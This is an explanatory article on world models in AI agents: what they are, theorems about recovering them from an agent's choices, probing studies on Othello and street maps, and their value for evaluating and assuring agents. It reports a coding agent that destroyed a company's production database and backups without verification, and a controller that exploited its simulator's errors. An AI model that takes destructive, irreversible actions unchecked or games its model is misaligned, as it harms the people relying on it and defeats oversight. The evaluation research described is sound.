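# World-model reasoning in AI agents: how it works, how it is measured, and what it adds to evaluation and governance

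## What it means for an agent to reason over a world model

In world-model reasoning, an AI system learns a model of its environment from data, uses it to predict the effects of its available actions, and chooses an action based on those predictions. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed something similar for human thought in the 1940s. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from trial, error and reward, later built the idea into neural networks. Developers now apply it to language-model systems that browse websites, write code and administer computers.

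### The basic terms

An agent is an AI system that takes a sequence of actions in an environment to reach a goal. Suppose a company asks an agent to free 40 gigabytes on a server whose disk is almost full. The agent finds a folder of about that size called "old_exports", whose files nobody has changed for eight months. The agent predicts that no program uses the folder, and deletes it.

The state is the set of facts about the environment at a given moment that affect what happens next. On the server, it includes which files exist, how large they are, which programs will read them, and whether copies exist elsewhere. The agent never sees the whole state, so it infers the rest from observations, such as the output of the commands it ran. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes the environment's state from the agent's learned representation of it, because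 the two may differ. For example, an agent that observes that a file was last changed eight months ago might infer that no program uses it, but this inference is weak because a program can read a file every month without changing it.

An action is a step the agent takes, here the delete command. The transition function gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s:

$$P(s' \mid s, a)$$

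A world model is a learned approximation of this function. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines the approximation precisely by requiring the estimated probability to lie within a fixed error ε of the true one. On a server, the true function hardly involves chance. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software transitions as largely deterministic, though they branch on error codes, permission checks and edge cases. The uncertainty about the deletion is therefore mainly about s, the state the agent starts from. An agent that understands the delete command perfectly can still mispredict the result if it is wrong about who reads the folder.

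A rollout is a chain of predicted states that the agent produces by repeatedly applying its world model to imagined actions. In the server example, the agent correctly predicts one step ahead that the folder will be gone and 40 gigabytes will be free. Many steps later, on the last night of the month, a billing program may look for its files in old_exports and stop because they are gone. A plan is an intended sequence of actions, such as listing the large folders, picking one, deleting it and checking the free space. The agent may state its plan in text, or researchers may infer it from the agent's internals. The final outcome is the end state of the task, which a grader marks as success or failure regardless of the route the agent took.

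### From Craik to language-model agents

In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) suggested that an organism that carries in its head a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives and react to future situations before they arise. Craik compared such a model to Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a device of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations so that its output follows the water level. On this account, thought translates events into symbols, works on the symbols, and translates the result back. A bridge designer can thus work out whether a bridge will bear a train without the expense of building it first. Craik also noted that any working model is an analogy and is bound to break down somewhere.

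Researchers applied the idea to neural networks around 1990. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. A 2018 paper by Ha and Schmidhuber, also titled *World Models*, made the approach influential in modern deep learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes that work as reviving a 28-year-old architecture that newer tools had made practical for images.

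Their agent, which played a car-racing game, had three parts. A vision part compressed each video frame into 32 numbers. A memory part took the compressed frame, the agent's action and its own running summary of the past, and produced a probability distribution over the next compressed frame. A controller with only 867 parameters used the compressed frame and the memory part's summary to set steering, acceleration and braking. The researchers first recorded 10,000 episodes of random driving, trained the vision and memory parts on them without any reward, and then tuned the controller to score well. When the controller received only the compressed frame, the car wobbled and missed sharp corners, averaging 632 points over 100 random tracks. With the memory part's summary added, it averaged 906, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game.

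In a second experiment, with the shooting game VizDoom, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely in a version of the game simulated by the memory part, then transferred it successfully to the real game. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), adds that a controller can learn to exploit the model's mistakes, a risk that extends well beyond games. The researchers had to make the simulated game noisier to discourage this.

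Researchers long disputed whether agents need world models. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent that keeps sensing and reacting can do without an internal one. Several of the field's best-known researchers now take the opposite view, including Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis and Yoshua Bengio, according to Quanta Magazine. Richens and colleagues also argue against Brooks, with a proof that agents competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a world model.

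Agents that use language models can forecast the effects of their actions in prose. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) presents WebDreamer, an agent for using websites. For each candidate click, a language model writes a short description of what the click would change, then does the same for a possible follow-up action. The model scores these simulated sequences, and the agent carries out the first action of the best one. Zhu explains that a language model might be able to do this because its training text is full of actions and their consequences, so learning to predict the next word can also teach it what tends to follow an action. The resulting world model is implicit, meaning that it is held in the network's weights rather than in a separate component. Zhu also cautions that ordinary language training does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar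 interventions or long sequences of steps.

### Four things that share the name

Some researchers use "world model" to mean only a representation of the present state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network holds the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. The paper's definition requires that some simple function can read the position from the network's internal activity, but not that the network can predict what happens if the robot turns left. The model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can read the position directly from the camera input, because otherwise the network has contributed nothing. Accurate prediction alone is not enough, since a lookup table could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe without containing anything worth calling a model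 of the game.

In reinforcement learning, "world model" means a predictor of what actions will change, which is the sense defined above. An agent can have a world model in the other sense without having one in this sense. On the server, for example, it might correctly represent that the billing program reads old_exports and still fail to predict that the program will crash without it.

The term also covers generators of realistic scenes. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (World Labs, 2026) sorts world models by their output. Renderers produce pixels for people to look at. A renderer's aerial shot of a city can look flawless, yet the buildings fall apart when someone tries to drive between them. Simulators produce state, meaning geometry and physics that a program can compute with. Developers use simulators to train robots and other agents. Planners produce actions. World Labs, which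 builds world models, considers simulators the most consequential of the three. It has a commercial interest in that ranking, but the taxonomy is useful without it.

Chu and colleagues distinguish world models, which are descriptive and estimate how things change, from planners, which are normative and pick actions to serve an objective. Their usage is better for investigating failures. If an agent deletes a folder that the billing program needs, it may have forecast the effects wrongly, or it may have forecast them correctly but given too little weight to the invoices. More accurate forecasts would fix only the first problem.

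Predictors also differ in how much they can do. Chu and colleagues start from one-step prediction, which may become unreliable when steps are chained together. A more capable model produces rollouts that stay usable over many steps, respond sensibly to a change of action, and obey the rules of the domain. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a forecast that the server will run normally tonight whether or not the agent deletes the folder is coherent but doesn't help the agent decide. The most demanding ability is revising the model when its predictions fail. In the server example, that would mean tracing the billing failure to the assumption that unchanged files are unused, keeping the correction for later tasks, and testing it before relying on it.

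### Having a world model and using one

A system can have a world model without using it to compare possible actions. Chu and colleagues mention weather emulators, which forecast the atmosphere but take no actions. The racing agent is a less obvious example. Its controller read the memory part's summary, which held information about what was likely to come next, and turned it directly into a steering command without comparing alternatives. Ha and Schmidhuber liken this to a baseball batter, who has no time to think through possible futures and swings on instinct. The increase from 632 to 906 points therefore came from using a predictive model's features, without any planning.

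Some systems predict the future only during training. Zhu describes Fast-WAM, which learns to predict future video frames together with actions. After training, it generates only actions, and it performs about as well as systems that generate both.

Strictly speaking, an agent reasons over a world model only if its forecasts for different actions affect which action it takes. This is hard to tell from its behavior. An agent that deletes old_exports out of habit, because old folders were usually safe to delete in training, issues the same command as one that worked through the consequences. Examining the agent's internal activity does not settle the question by itself either. Li and colleagues say that a network uses a world model, in their sense of a represented state, when that state is sufficient to determine the network's output, which is a much stricter condition than the information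 being present somewhere in its activity.

### Four ways the deletion can turn out

The agent's prediction that nothing uses the folder can be right or wrong, and either way the outcome can be good or bad.

| | Good final outcome | Bad final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction right** | Nothing used the folder. The space is free and every program runs. | Nothing used the folder, but an unrelated log file fills the freed space before the grader checks the disk. |
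| **Prediction wrong** | The billing program needed the folder. It switches to a backup on another machine, which the agent knew nothing about. The space is free and every program runs. | The billing program needed the folder, no copy exists, and the month's invoices fail. |

A grader who checks the free space and the running programs passes both agents in the left-hand column. Suppose the company sends the agent to 100 servers, where it makes the same wrong prediction each time, and 90 of the servers happen to have a backup. The agent passes 90 percent of the time even though every prediction is wrong. The same agent would score zero on servers without backups. When a right prediction is followed by a bad outcome, a developer who trains the agent on its failures will be correcting a sound judgement.

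The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records that in April 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wiped the live data of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, and caused a 30-hour outage. Tom's Hardware later reported that the cloud provider had restored the data, apparently in full. The recovery depended on a backup the agent had no part in, so someone who inspected only the database would have reached opposite verdicts before and after it, even though nothing had changed about whatever the agent had predicted. That prediction is hard to establish. According to Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the model's explanation afterwards was that it had guessed and skipped verification, but an explanation produced after the event is weak evidence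 of what went on before it.

### What an evaluator can look at

The most common evidence is the final outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes the outcome from what the agent reports. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Anthropic calls the complete record of an attempt, including tool calls and reasoning, the transcript. For the deletion example, an evaluator would need to split the transcript into what happened and what the agent expected.

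The action record is the log of what the agent did, saw and said during the task, excluding its stated plans and predictions, which are a separate kind of evidence. In the server example, the record could show an evaluator whether the agent checked which programs open the folder or looked for a backup. If the agent wrote "no program uses this folder" before deleting it, the evaluator can check whether that was true, even when the task ended well. Such tests are fairly easy in software, because the evaluator can run the command on a copy of the system and compare the result with the prediction.

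The fourth kind is internal activity, the numbers the network computes as it runs. Researchers can train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen fact from those numbers, to check whether the network represented the folder as in use when it wrote that the folder was unused. This usually requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack.

This extra evidence takes effort to collect, and it can mislead. An agent may write down a prediction that had no influence on its choice, and a probe may pick up information that the network never uses. The central question is what the action record, the stated predictions and the internal activity add for an evaluator who already knows the final outcome. They need to add assurance, meaning justified confidence that the system will behave acceptably in use, including in untested situations. For the agent that passed because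 of a backup, the test is whether the company could have used any of this evidence to spot the risk before sending the agent to a server without a backup.

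## What an agent's behaviour proves about its world model

Richens and colleagues prove that broadly competent agents must contain a world model, and their proof gives a procedure for extracting it. The procedure estimates each probability P(s′ | s, a) and bounds the error of the estimate. Its only input is the agent's choices, which a company can observe even when it cannot look inside the agent.

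### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem applies to a simplified environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities never change, the agent sees the full state at every step, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. This last condition excludes environments where permanent damage is possible. For example, the theorem does not cover a server where an agent can delete a folder that has no copy, because nothing the agent does afterwards can return the server to its earlier state.

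A sub-goal specifies a state to reach or an action to take, and whether this must happen now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is an ordered list of sub-goals, and its depth n is the length of the list. "Eventually restart the web service when it has crashed, then find it running at the next step" has depth 2. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in Richens and colleagues' example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. A competent robot looks for the engineer if the repair is difficult, so its choice is evidence of how likely the repair is to succeed.

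The theorem measures competence against the best possible agent in the same environment. An agent with failure rate δ must satisfy, for every goal of depth up to n,

$$P(\text{agent achieves the goal}) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves the goal})$$

where π stands for any policy, meaning a rule that picks an action given the goal and what has happened so far. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent achieves a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 45 percent of the time. The proof also assumes that the agent never randomizes.

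### Reading a probability from the agent's choices

Suppose that restarting a crashed web service works with probability 0.3, and an evaluator wants to find out whether the agent's choices reflect this. The evaluator gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can take action A first, then try to restart the crashed service 25 times and succeed at most k times. Or it can take action B first, then make the same 25 attempts and succeed more than k times. The first action only shows which option the agent has picked. The agent has to return to the crashed state between attempts, which is always possible in this kind of environment.

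The number of successes X in m attempts follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin:

$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{r=0}^{k} \binom{m}{r} P^{r} (1-P)^{m-r}$$

The best possible agent picks whichever option is more likely. With 25 attempts and P = 0.3, the chance of at most 6 successes is 34 percent, and the chance of at most 7 is 51 percent. As the evaluator raises k from zero, the agent therefore chooses "more than k" until k reaches 7, when it switches to "at most k". Dividing the switching point by the number of attempts gives 7/25, or 0.28, which is close to the true 0.3.

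An imperfect agent may switch early or late, but its failure rate limits how early or late. If δ is 0.1, the agent may pick the less likely option only when that option's chance is at least 90 percent of the other's. At k = 7 the chances are 51 and 49 percent, so the agent may pick either option. At k = 8 they are 68 and 32 percent, so it must pick "at most 8". The estimate is therefore either 0.28 or 0.32. By repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state, the evaluator recovers the whole transition function.

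These goals are odd, since nobody deploys an agent to make sure that restarts fail at least 18 times out of 25. However, the evaluator needs only the agent's first action each time, so the agent never has to carry out the plan. The proof also requires competence only on a small set of such goals, although the theorem is stated for every goal up to depth n.

### How large the error can be

The theorem guarantees that each estimate P̂ satisfies

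$$|\hat{P} - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening action takes one, so 25 attempts correspond to n = 51. With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the numerator is 0.5 and the denominator is 50 × 0.9 = 45. The square root of 0.5/45 is about 0.105, so the estimate lies between 0.395 and 0.605. The table gives the bound for other values, keeping δ at 0.1.

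| True probability | n = 51 | n = 501 | n = 5,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| 0.001 | 0.0067 | 0.0021 | 0.0007 |

For a probability of 0.001, the bound is over six times the probability at n = 51 and does not fall below 0.001 until n reaches about 2,200. At n = 51 the procedure would return an estimate of zero, because a 1-in-1,000 event has a 97.5 percent chance of never happening in 25 attempts. The agent therefore picks "at most 0", just as it would if the event were impossible.

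Competence at long tasks therefore does not guarantee knowledge of rare events. Suppose a command has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting the disk each time it runs. An agent that thinks this can't happen makes the same choices on the procedure's goals as one that knows the true figure. Other goals could reveal the difference, but an evaluator would have to think of testing those goals. A company that runs the command 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of at least one corrupted disk.

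Greater goal depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9) has the same bound at a depth of n = 451 as the agent above has at n = 51. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with even modest success at very long goals must have learned an accurate model.

### Why short-sighted agents are exempt

The argument fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other procedure would work either. To reach a desired state at the next step, an agent only has to know which action is most likely to get there. If restarting the service is more likely to work than reinstalling it, the agent should restart it, whether the chances are 90 and 80 percent or 2 and 1 percent. Perfect one-step choices are compatible with any value of a given transition probability. Longer goals reveal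 more because they let the evaluator compare the number of successes with a known threshold.

This matters for tests that check the result immediately after an action. If a test checks whether the disk has free space after one command, an agent can pass by ranking the commands correctly, without knowing what will happen to the billing program at the end of the month.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, using ten agents for each amount of experience. Every agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely on some goals. This makes δ equal to 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee for these agents.

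The procedure still recovered good estimates on average. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents with 10,000. The error fell roughly as n^(−1/2), where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate was at most 4 percent. Estimates from an agent that could handle goals four times as deep therefore had about half the error.

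Giving the same agent deeper goals soon made little difference to the error. For the most experienced agents, the average error was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.032 at depth 100 and 0.031 at depth 600. By depth 100, the procedure had probably recovered the agent's world model, and the remaining error was in that model.

Each agent in the experiment estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with those estimates, so it had an explicit world model by design. Recovering that model from the agent's choices alone is an achievement, but the experiment does not test the more surprising claim that agents without a built-in model acquire one anyway.

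### Two older claims

Richens and colleagues accept that later agents without explicit models have largely borne out the view in Brooks's "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that intelligent behaviour doesn't require such models. But they argue that developers of these agents can't avoid the difficulty of learning a model, because an agent that becomes competent at goals requiring many steps will have learned one implicitly. Brooks could still be right about how best to build agents, and about tasks where only the immediate outcome matters.

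According to *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, shows only that there is an optimal controller whose action depends solely on the system's state. This is much weaker than the common reading, that any good controller of a system must have a model of that system, which makes the theorem seem similar to the new one. The dependence on the state can be trivial. If the best policy for a building is to leave the heating on all the time, a heater with no controls would qualify as a model of the building.

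### Randomness and hidden facts

Real agents often randomize, and they rarely see everything. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to both cases. For an agent that randomizes, the evaluator looks for the point where the agent's more frequent choice changes. With m attempts, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

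With 25 attempts and δ = 0.1, the bound for a probability of 0.5 rises from 0.105 to about 0.19. For a probability of 0.001, it is about 0.07, or 70 times the probability. The failure rate must also be below one half. An agent that flips a coin between the two options achieves at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything, so its choices are not evidence of a world model.

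Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. For agents that don't randomize, each goal can be a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures, such as two successful restarts in a row or five failed ones. The error then shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than in the original theorem.

Cifuentes points out that the theorem's extension to hidden facts is less useful than it sounds. The goals still refer to the true state, including parts the agent can't see, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Because the goals have no time limit, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random after its opening action. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the true transition probabilities at all. This gap is serious in the server example, where the agent's main uncertainty is about which programs read the folder,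 because the theorem does not show that a competent agent knows hidden facts of that kind.

### When the environment changes

An agent can also be general in the sense that it copes with changes to its environment. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent which makes near-optimal decisions under a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model, a model of which facts influence which others. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To assess these patients well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. The proof resembles the one above. It mixes changes in varying proportions and finds the mixture at which the best decision flips.

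An agent needs more knowledge to cope with changes to its environment than to pursue new goals in a fixed one. Suppose slow responses and an oversized log file always appear together on a server. The transition function gives the probability that they appear together after each action, but not whether one causes the other. An agent can pursue any goal on that server without knowing whether one causes the other. But if an engineer caps the size of the log file, the agent needs to know whether the oversized file was causing the slow responses to predict whether they will continue.

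This result is closer to the company's problem, since moving an agent from servers with backups to servers without them is a change in the environment. However, the proof covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as a diagnosis, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents that act. The proof also requires that the agent perform well under changes to every relevant variable, and a company that had tested this would already have tried the agent on servers without backups.

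### Can any agent be that competent?

The main published criticism concerns the assumption that an agent has the same failure rate on all goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that any imperfect agent without memory exceeds any fixed failure rate once goals become deep enough, because small shortfalls multiply. If an agent does 1 percent worse than the best possible agent on some goal, it does more than 10 percent worse on a task that repeats the goal 11 times.

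This weakens the idea that deeper goals always bring a better guarantee, though it does not refute the original theorem, which fixes a maximum depth. Suppose each added sub-goal reduces an agent's success, relative to the best possible, by 1 percent. The product (n − 1)(1 − δ) then peaks at about 36, near n = 100, so for a probability of 0.5 the bound never falls below about 0.12, however deep the goals.

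Lu and colleagues also show that an evaluator can't skip the assumption, because when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can always construct a false environment in which the same behavior counts as competent. An evaluator who infers a world model by asking what would make the agent's behavior sensible may therefore infer the wrong one. The evaluator has to check the agent's performance against the real environment.

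Their alternative is to certify one transition at a time. The evaluator checks whether the agent's either-or choices fit the true probability of that transition, and makes no claim about other transitions. In a maze with 625 positions, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when these were placed at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed at uncertified ones. The method also gives a tighter error bound, 0.67 percent against 5.31 percent in one comparison. Part of that gap arises because the new formula assumes 100 attempts, while the old one assumes 100 sub-goals, or about 50 attempts.

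The method only works if the evaluator already knows the true probability or has a good estimate of it. It can therefore confirm that an agent knows something the evaluator knows, but it can't reveal a danger the evaluator has missed. A failed certification is also ambiguous, since the agent may have a wrong model or plan badly with a correct one.

### Language-model agents

Later work on language models sometimes cites the theorem in broad terms. For example, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which introduces a language model that simulates agents' environments, says the theorem establishes that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents. There appears to be no published attempt to run the extraction on a language-model agent, and so no direct evidence of how well it would work.

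The closest work, *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026), relaxes the theorem to cover agents that do well on most tasks. It shows that such agents have a partial world model, covering the actions that reliably work for them. The proof assumes that an agent's failures on different tasks are independent. This is doubtful for real agents, since one mistaken belief can cause failures on many related tasks. In the paper's experiments, a language model predicted the results of moving blocks with a simulated robot arm. With three blocks, a search that used these predictions for every possible move found no reward within four simulations. When the language model first narrowed down the moves, the search found a reward after 2.75 simulations on average. This shows that a language model can be a useful predictor, but the researchers asked for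 its predictions directly and did not infer them from its choices.

Extraction would face several practical problems. A server has no manageable list of states. The goals also require arithmetic, so an agent that knew the true probability but misjudged the binomial odds would seem to have a wrong model. Language models also bring associations from their training that are unrelated to the task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent moving around a grid picked up a useless key in 17 percent of runs. Given two paths, it favoured the one with a key, collecting the key 67 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If such preferences influence an agent's choices, the switching point no longer reflects the transition probabilities alone.

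### What this is worth as assurance

Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the agent's policy contains the information. Richens and colleagues state that it does not show that the agent uses a world model to plan. A huge table listing the right first action for every goal would pass the test without predicting anything.

The theorem's procedure recovers the environment's true dynamics, within the error bound, rather than the agent's beliefs about them, because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment. An evaluator investigating a wrong prediction needs the agent's mistaken model of those dynamics. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure can recover this model if the agent is instead assumed to have a world model and to act almost optimally according to it. For the agent that deleted old_exports, the evaluator would want to check that assumption.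 Probes may find knowledge that an agent has but fails to act on.

Applying the theorem in an evaluation is also circular, because the evaluator must first establish that the agent is competent across the relevant goals, and doing so already provides most of the assurance they wanted. Richens and colleagues hope that developers can extract models from capable agents for use in safety proposals that need an explicit world model. This would be valuable in environments that people don't understand well, but competence is also hardest to verify there.

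The theorem is more useful in reverse, as a way to find an agent's weaknesses. If an evaluator knows a transition probability and the agent's choices imply a value outside the error bound, the agent must be less competent than assumed on at least one of the goals in the procedure. The evaluator can learn this without letting the agent carry out any of the plans.

An informal version of this could help the company with 100 servers, although the theorem would no longer guarantee the result. Before the agent deletes anything, the company could let it choose between two ways to succeed at a task: correctly betting that the billing program will still run at the end of the month if the folder is gone, or correctly betting that it will fail. The company would specify that no backup exists, so that the choice reflects what the agent knows about the folder rather than its trust in a backup. If the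 agent bets that the program will run, the company learns of its mistake before the folder is deleted.

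## Whether the agent holds a correct picture of the present state

The agent that deleted old_exports had a mistaken picture of the server's state. Evaluators can look for this kind of error by reading what the network represents from its internal activity, or by comparing how the agent behaves after different histories. Researchers developed both methods mainly on board games and maps, where they know the true state at every step.

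### Training a probe

In the board game Othello, two players place discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc, and trapped discs change colour, so the legal moves depend on discs all over the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on the move lists of 20 million random legal games, without showing it a board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained model. Memorization does not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when the researchers removed all training games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

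The researchers first recorded the network's internal activity to find out whether it kept track of the board. After each of its eight layers, the network holds 512 numbers that summarize the game so far. The researchers paired these numbers with the true content of each square: black, white or empty.

They then trained probes on 80 percent of the pairs. For each possible answer, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the 512 numbers, and it picks the answer with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer of units, so it can also use combinations of numbers that a weighted sum can't capture.

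They tested the probes on the remaining 20 percent. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of probe on an untrained network with random weights and on a network that had learned from about 112,000 championship games. The table gives the share of squares each probe got wrong at its best layer.

| | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear probe** | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
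| **Nonlinear probe** | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Even the best result amounts to about one wrong square per board.

Finally, the researchers altered the represented board. They picked one square and adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because the network otherwise partly restored the original board from earlier activity. If the network uses the represented board to choose moves, its predictions should now fit the altered board. In 1,000 cases they did, averaging 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board could not occur in any legal game, so it could not have appeared in training. Those cases averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

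The linear probes did badly because they were trained to identify each disc by colour. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network represents each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the current player's point of view, so its code for a black disc changes every turn. With the squares labelled "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe could read the board, and simple vector arithmetic could control the network's predictions. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a fact. On the server, a probe for "the billing program reads this folder" might fail where a probe for "this folder is safe to delete" would succeed.

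### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. The list of moves fully determines an Othello board, so a powerful enough probe could reconstruct the board from a network that merely stored the moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues found that larger probes were more accurate. Testing the same probe on an untrained network guards against crediting a network with the probe's own computation. The nonlinear probe got about 75 percent of squares right on the untrained network, so an evaluator without that comparison could mistake 75 percent accuracy for evidence that a network had learned the board.

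An evaluator who skips the final step, altering the network's activity, also can't confirm that the network uses the information it holds. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) add in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activity, and that a standard probe can't show which one the network relies on.

Probes also need examples with known answers. In Othello, a short program can work out what is on every square. The company would need many folders whose users it had already identified, and its probe might still fail on an unfamiliar kind of folder. The company would also have to think of each question before it could train a probe to answer it. If nobody trains a probe for programs that run once a month, probing will not reveal that the agent has overlooked one.

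### Comparing routes to the same state

An evaluator who cannot see the network's activity can still test its behaviour, but checking only whether each next step is legal is a weak test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99 percent of positions because columns are rarely full.

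Their alternative compares the continuations a model allows after two histories. If both histories lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after each. If they lead to different states, some continuation is possible after one but not the other, and the model should allow it only where it is possible. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every step in it a probability above 1 percent. The extraction procedure of Richens and colleagues instead recovers transition probabilities from an agent's choices between goals.

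Vafa, Chen and colleagues applied the tests to models that had learned to give turn-by-turn directions on a Manhattan street map with 4,580 intersections. One model learned from the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, another from the shortest routes under varying simulated traffic, and a third from random wandering.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same state treated alike | Different states told apart |
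|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest in varied traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. The first model found the true shortest route for 97 percent of new trips. It appeared to have learned the map when judged by its outcomes, the legality of its turns and the probe, but it failed both new tests.

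The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by the third model's routes. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

A model's score on ordinary trips does not show how well it handles detours. To test this, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with the legal turn it had ranked lowest. The model trained on varied traffic completed 96 percent of trips without detours, 64 percent when they replaced 1 percent of its turns, and 4 percent when they replaced 10 percent.

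The model trained on random routes did far better, completing 97 percent of trips even when the researchers replaced half of its turns with random legal ones. Yet when two histories led to the same state, it treated them alike only half the time. A pair of histories fails this test if the model allows even a single continuation after one but not the other, so a pair can fail because the same turn has a probability of 1.1 percent after one history and 0.9 percent after the other. A low score on this test alone is therefore a poor predictor of failure.

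The Othello networks followed the same pattern. The one trained on championship games did poorly on both tests and failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves, while the one trained on random games did well. Expert games and shortest routes probably cover too few of the possible situations. Agents that learn mainly from records of successful work could have similar gaps.

Some of the original taxi results may depend on the design of the models and the test. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that adding layers improved performance substantially, while widening them hardly helped. It also limited the test to cases that required plans no longer than those in training, because a model with a coherent map might fail on longer ones through poor planning. Having too few layers can't fully explain the original results,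 because the original model for random routes already had 48.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in general-purpose language models, using puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a full set of clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it passed the same-state test 21 percent of the time, and the best of the eight models tested passed 53 percent of the time. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

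The company could run a version of this test on a copy of a server. The agent would learn that the billing program reads the old_exports folder, in one run by seeing a schedule of programs and in another by seeing the program's settings. If it protects the folder in only one of the runs, it is not tracking the fact reliably. The company would have to match what the agent could know from its observations, as well as the true state, because an agent that has never seen any sign of the billing program may reasonably act differently from one that has.

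### Using the state for a new task

A network may track the state only well enough for its original task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues test for this by giving a trained network a few examples of a new task that depends on the same state. A network that has learned the state should extend the examples correctly to new cases.

Researchers trained a network to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation. In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine the gravitational force on each planet. The researchers gave the network some of the true forces and trained it to predict the rest, but it did badly. They then used software to search for formulas that fitted its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the software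 found five different formulas, none of them Newton's law. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true state, the same procedure recovered the correct law.

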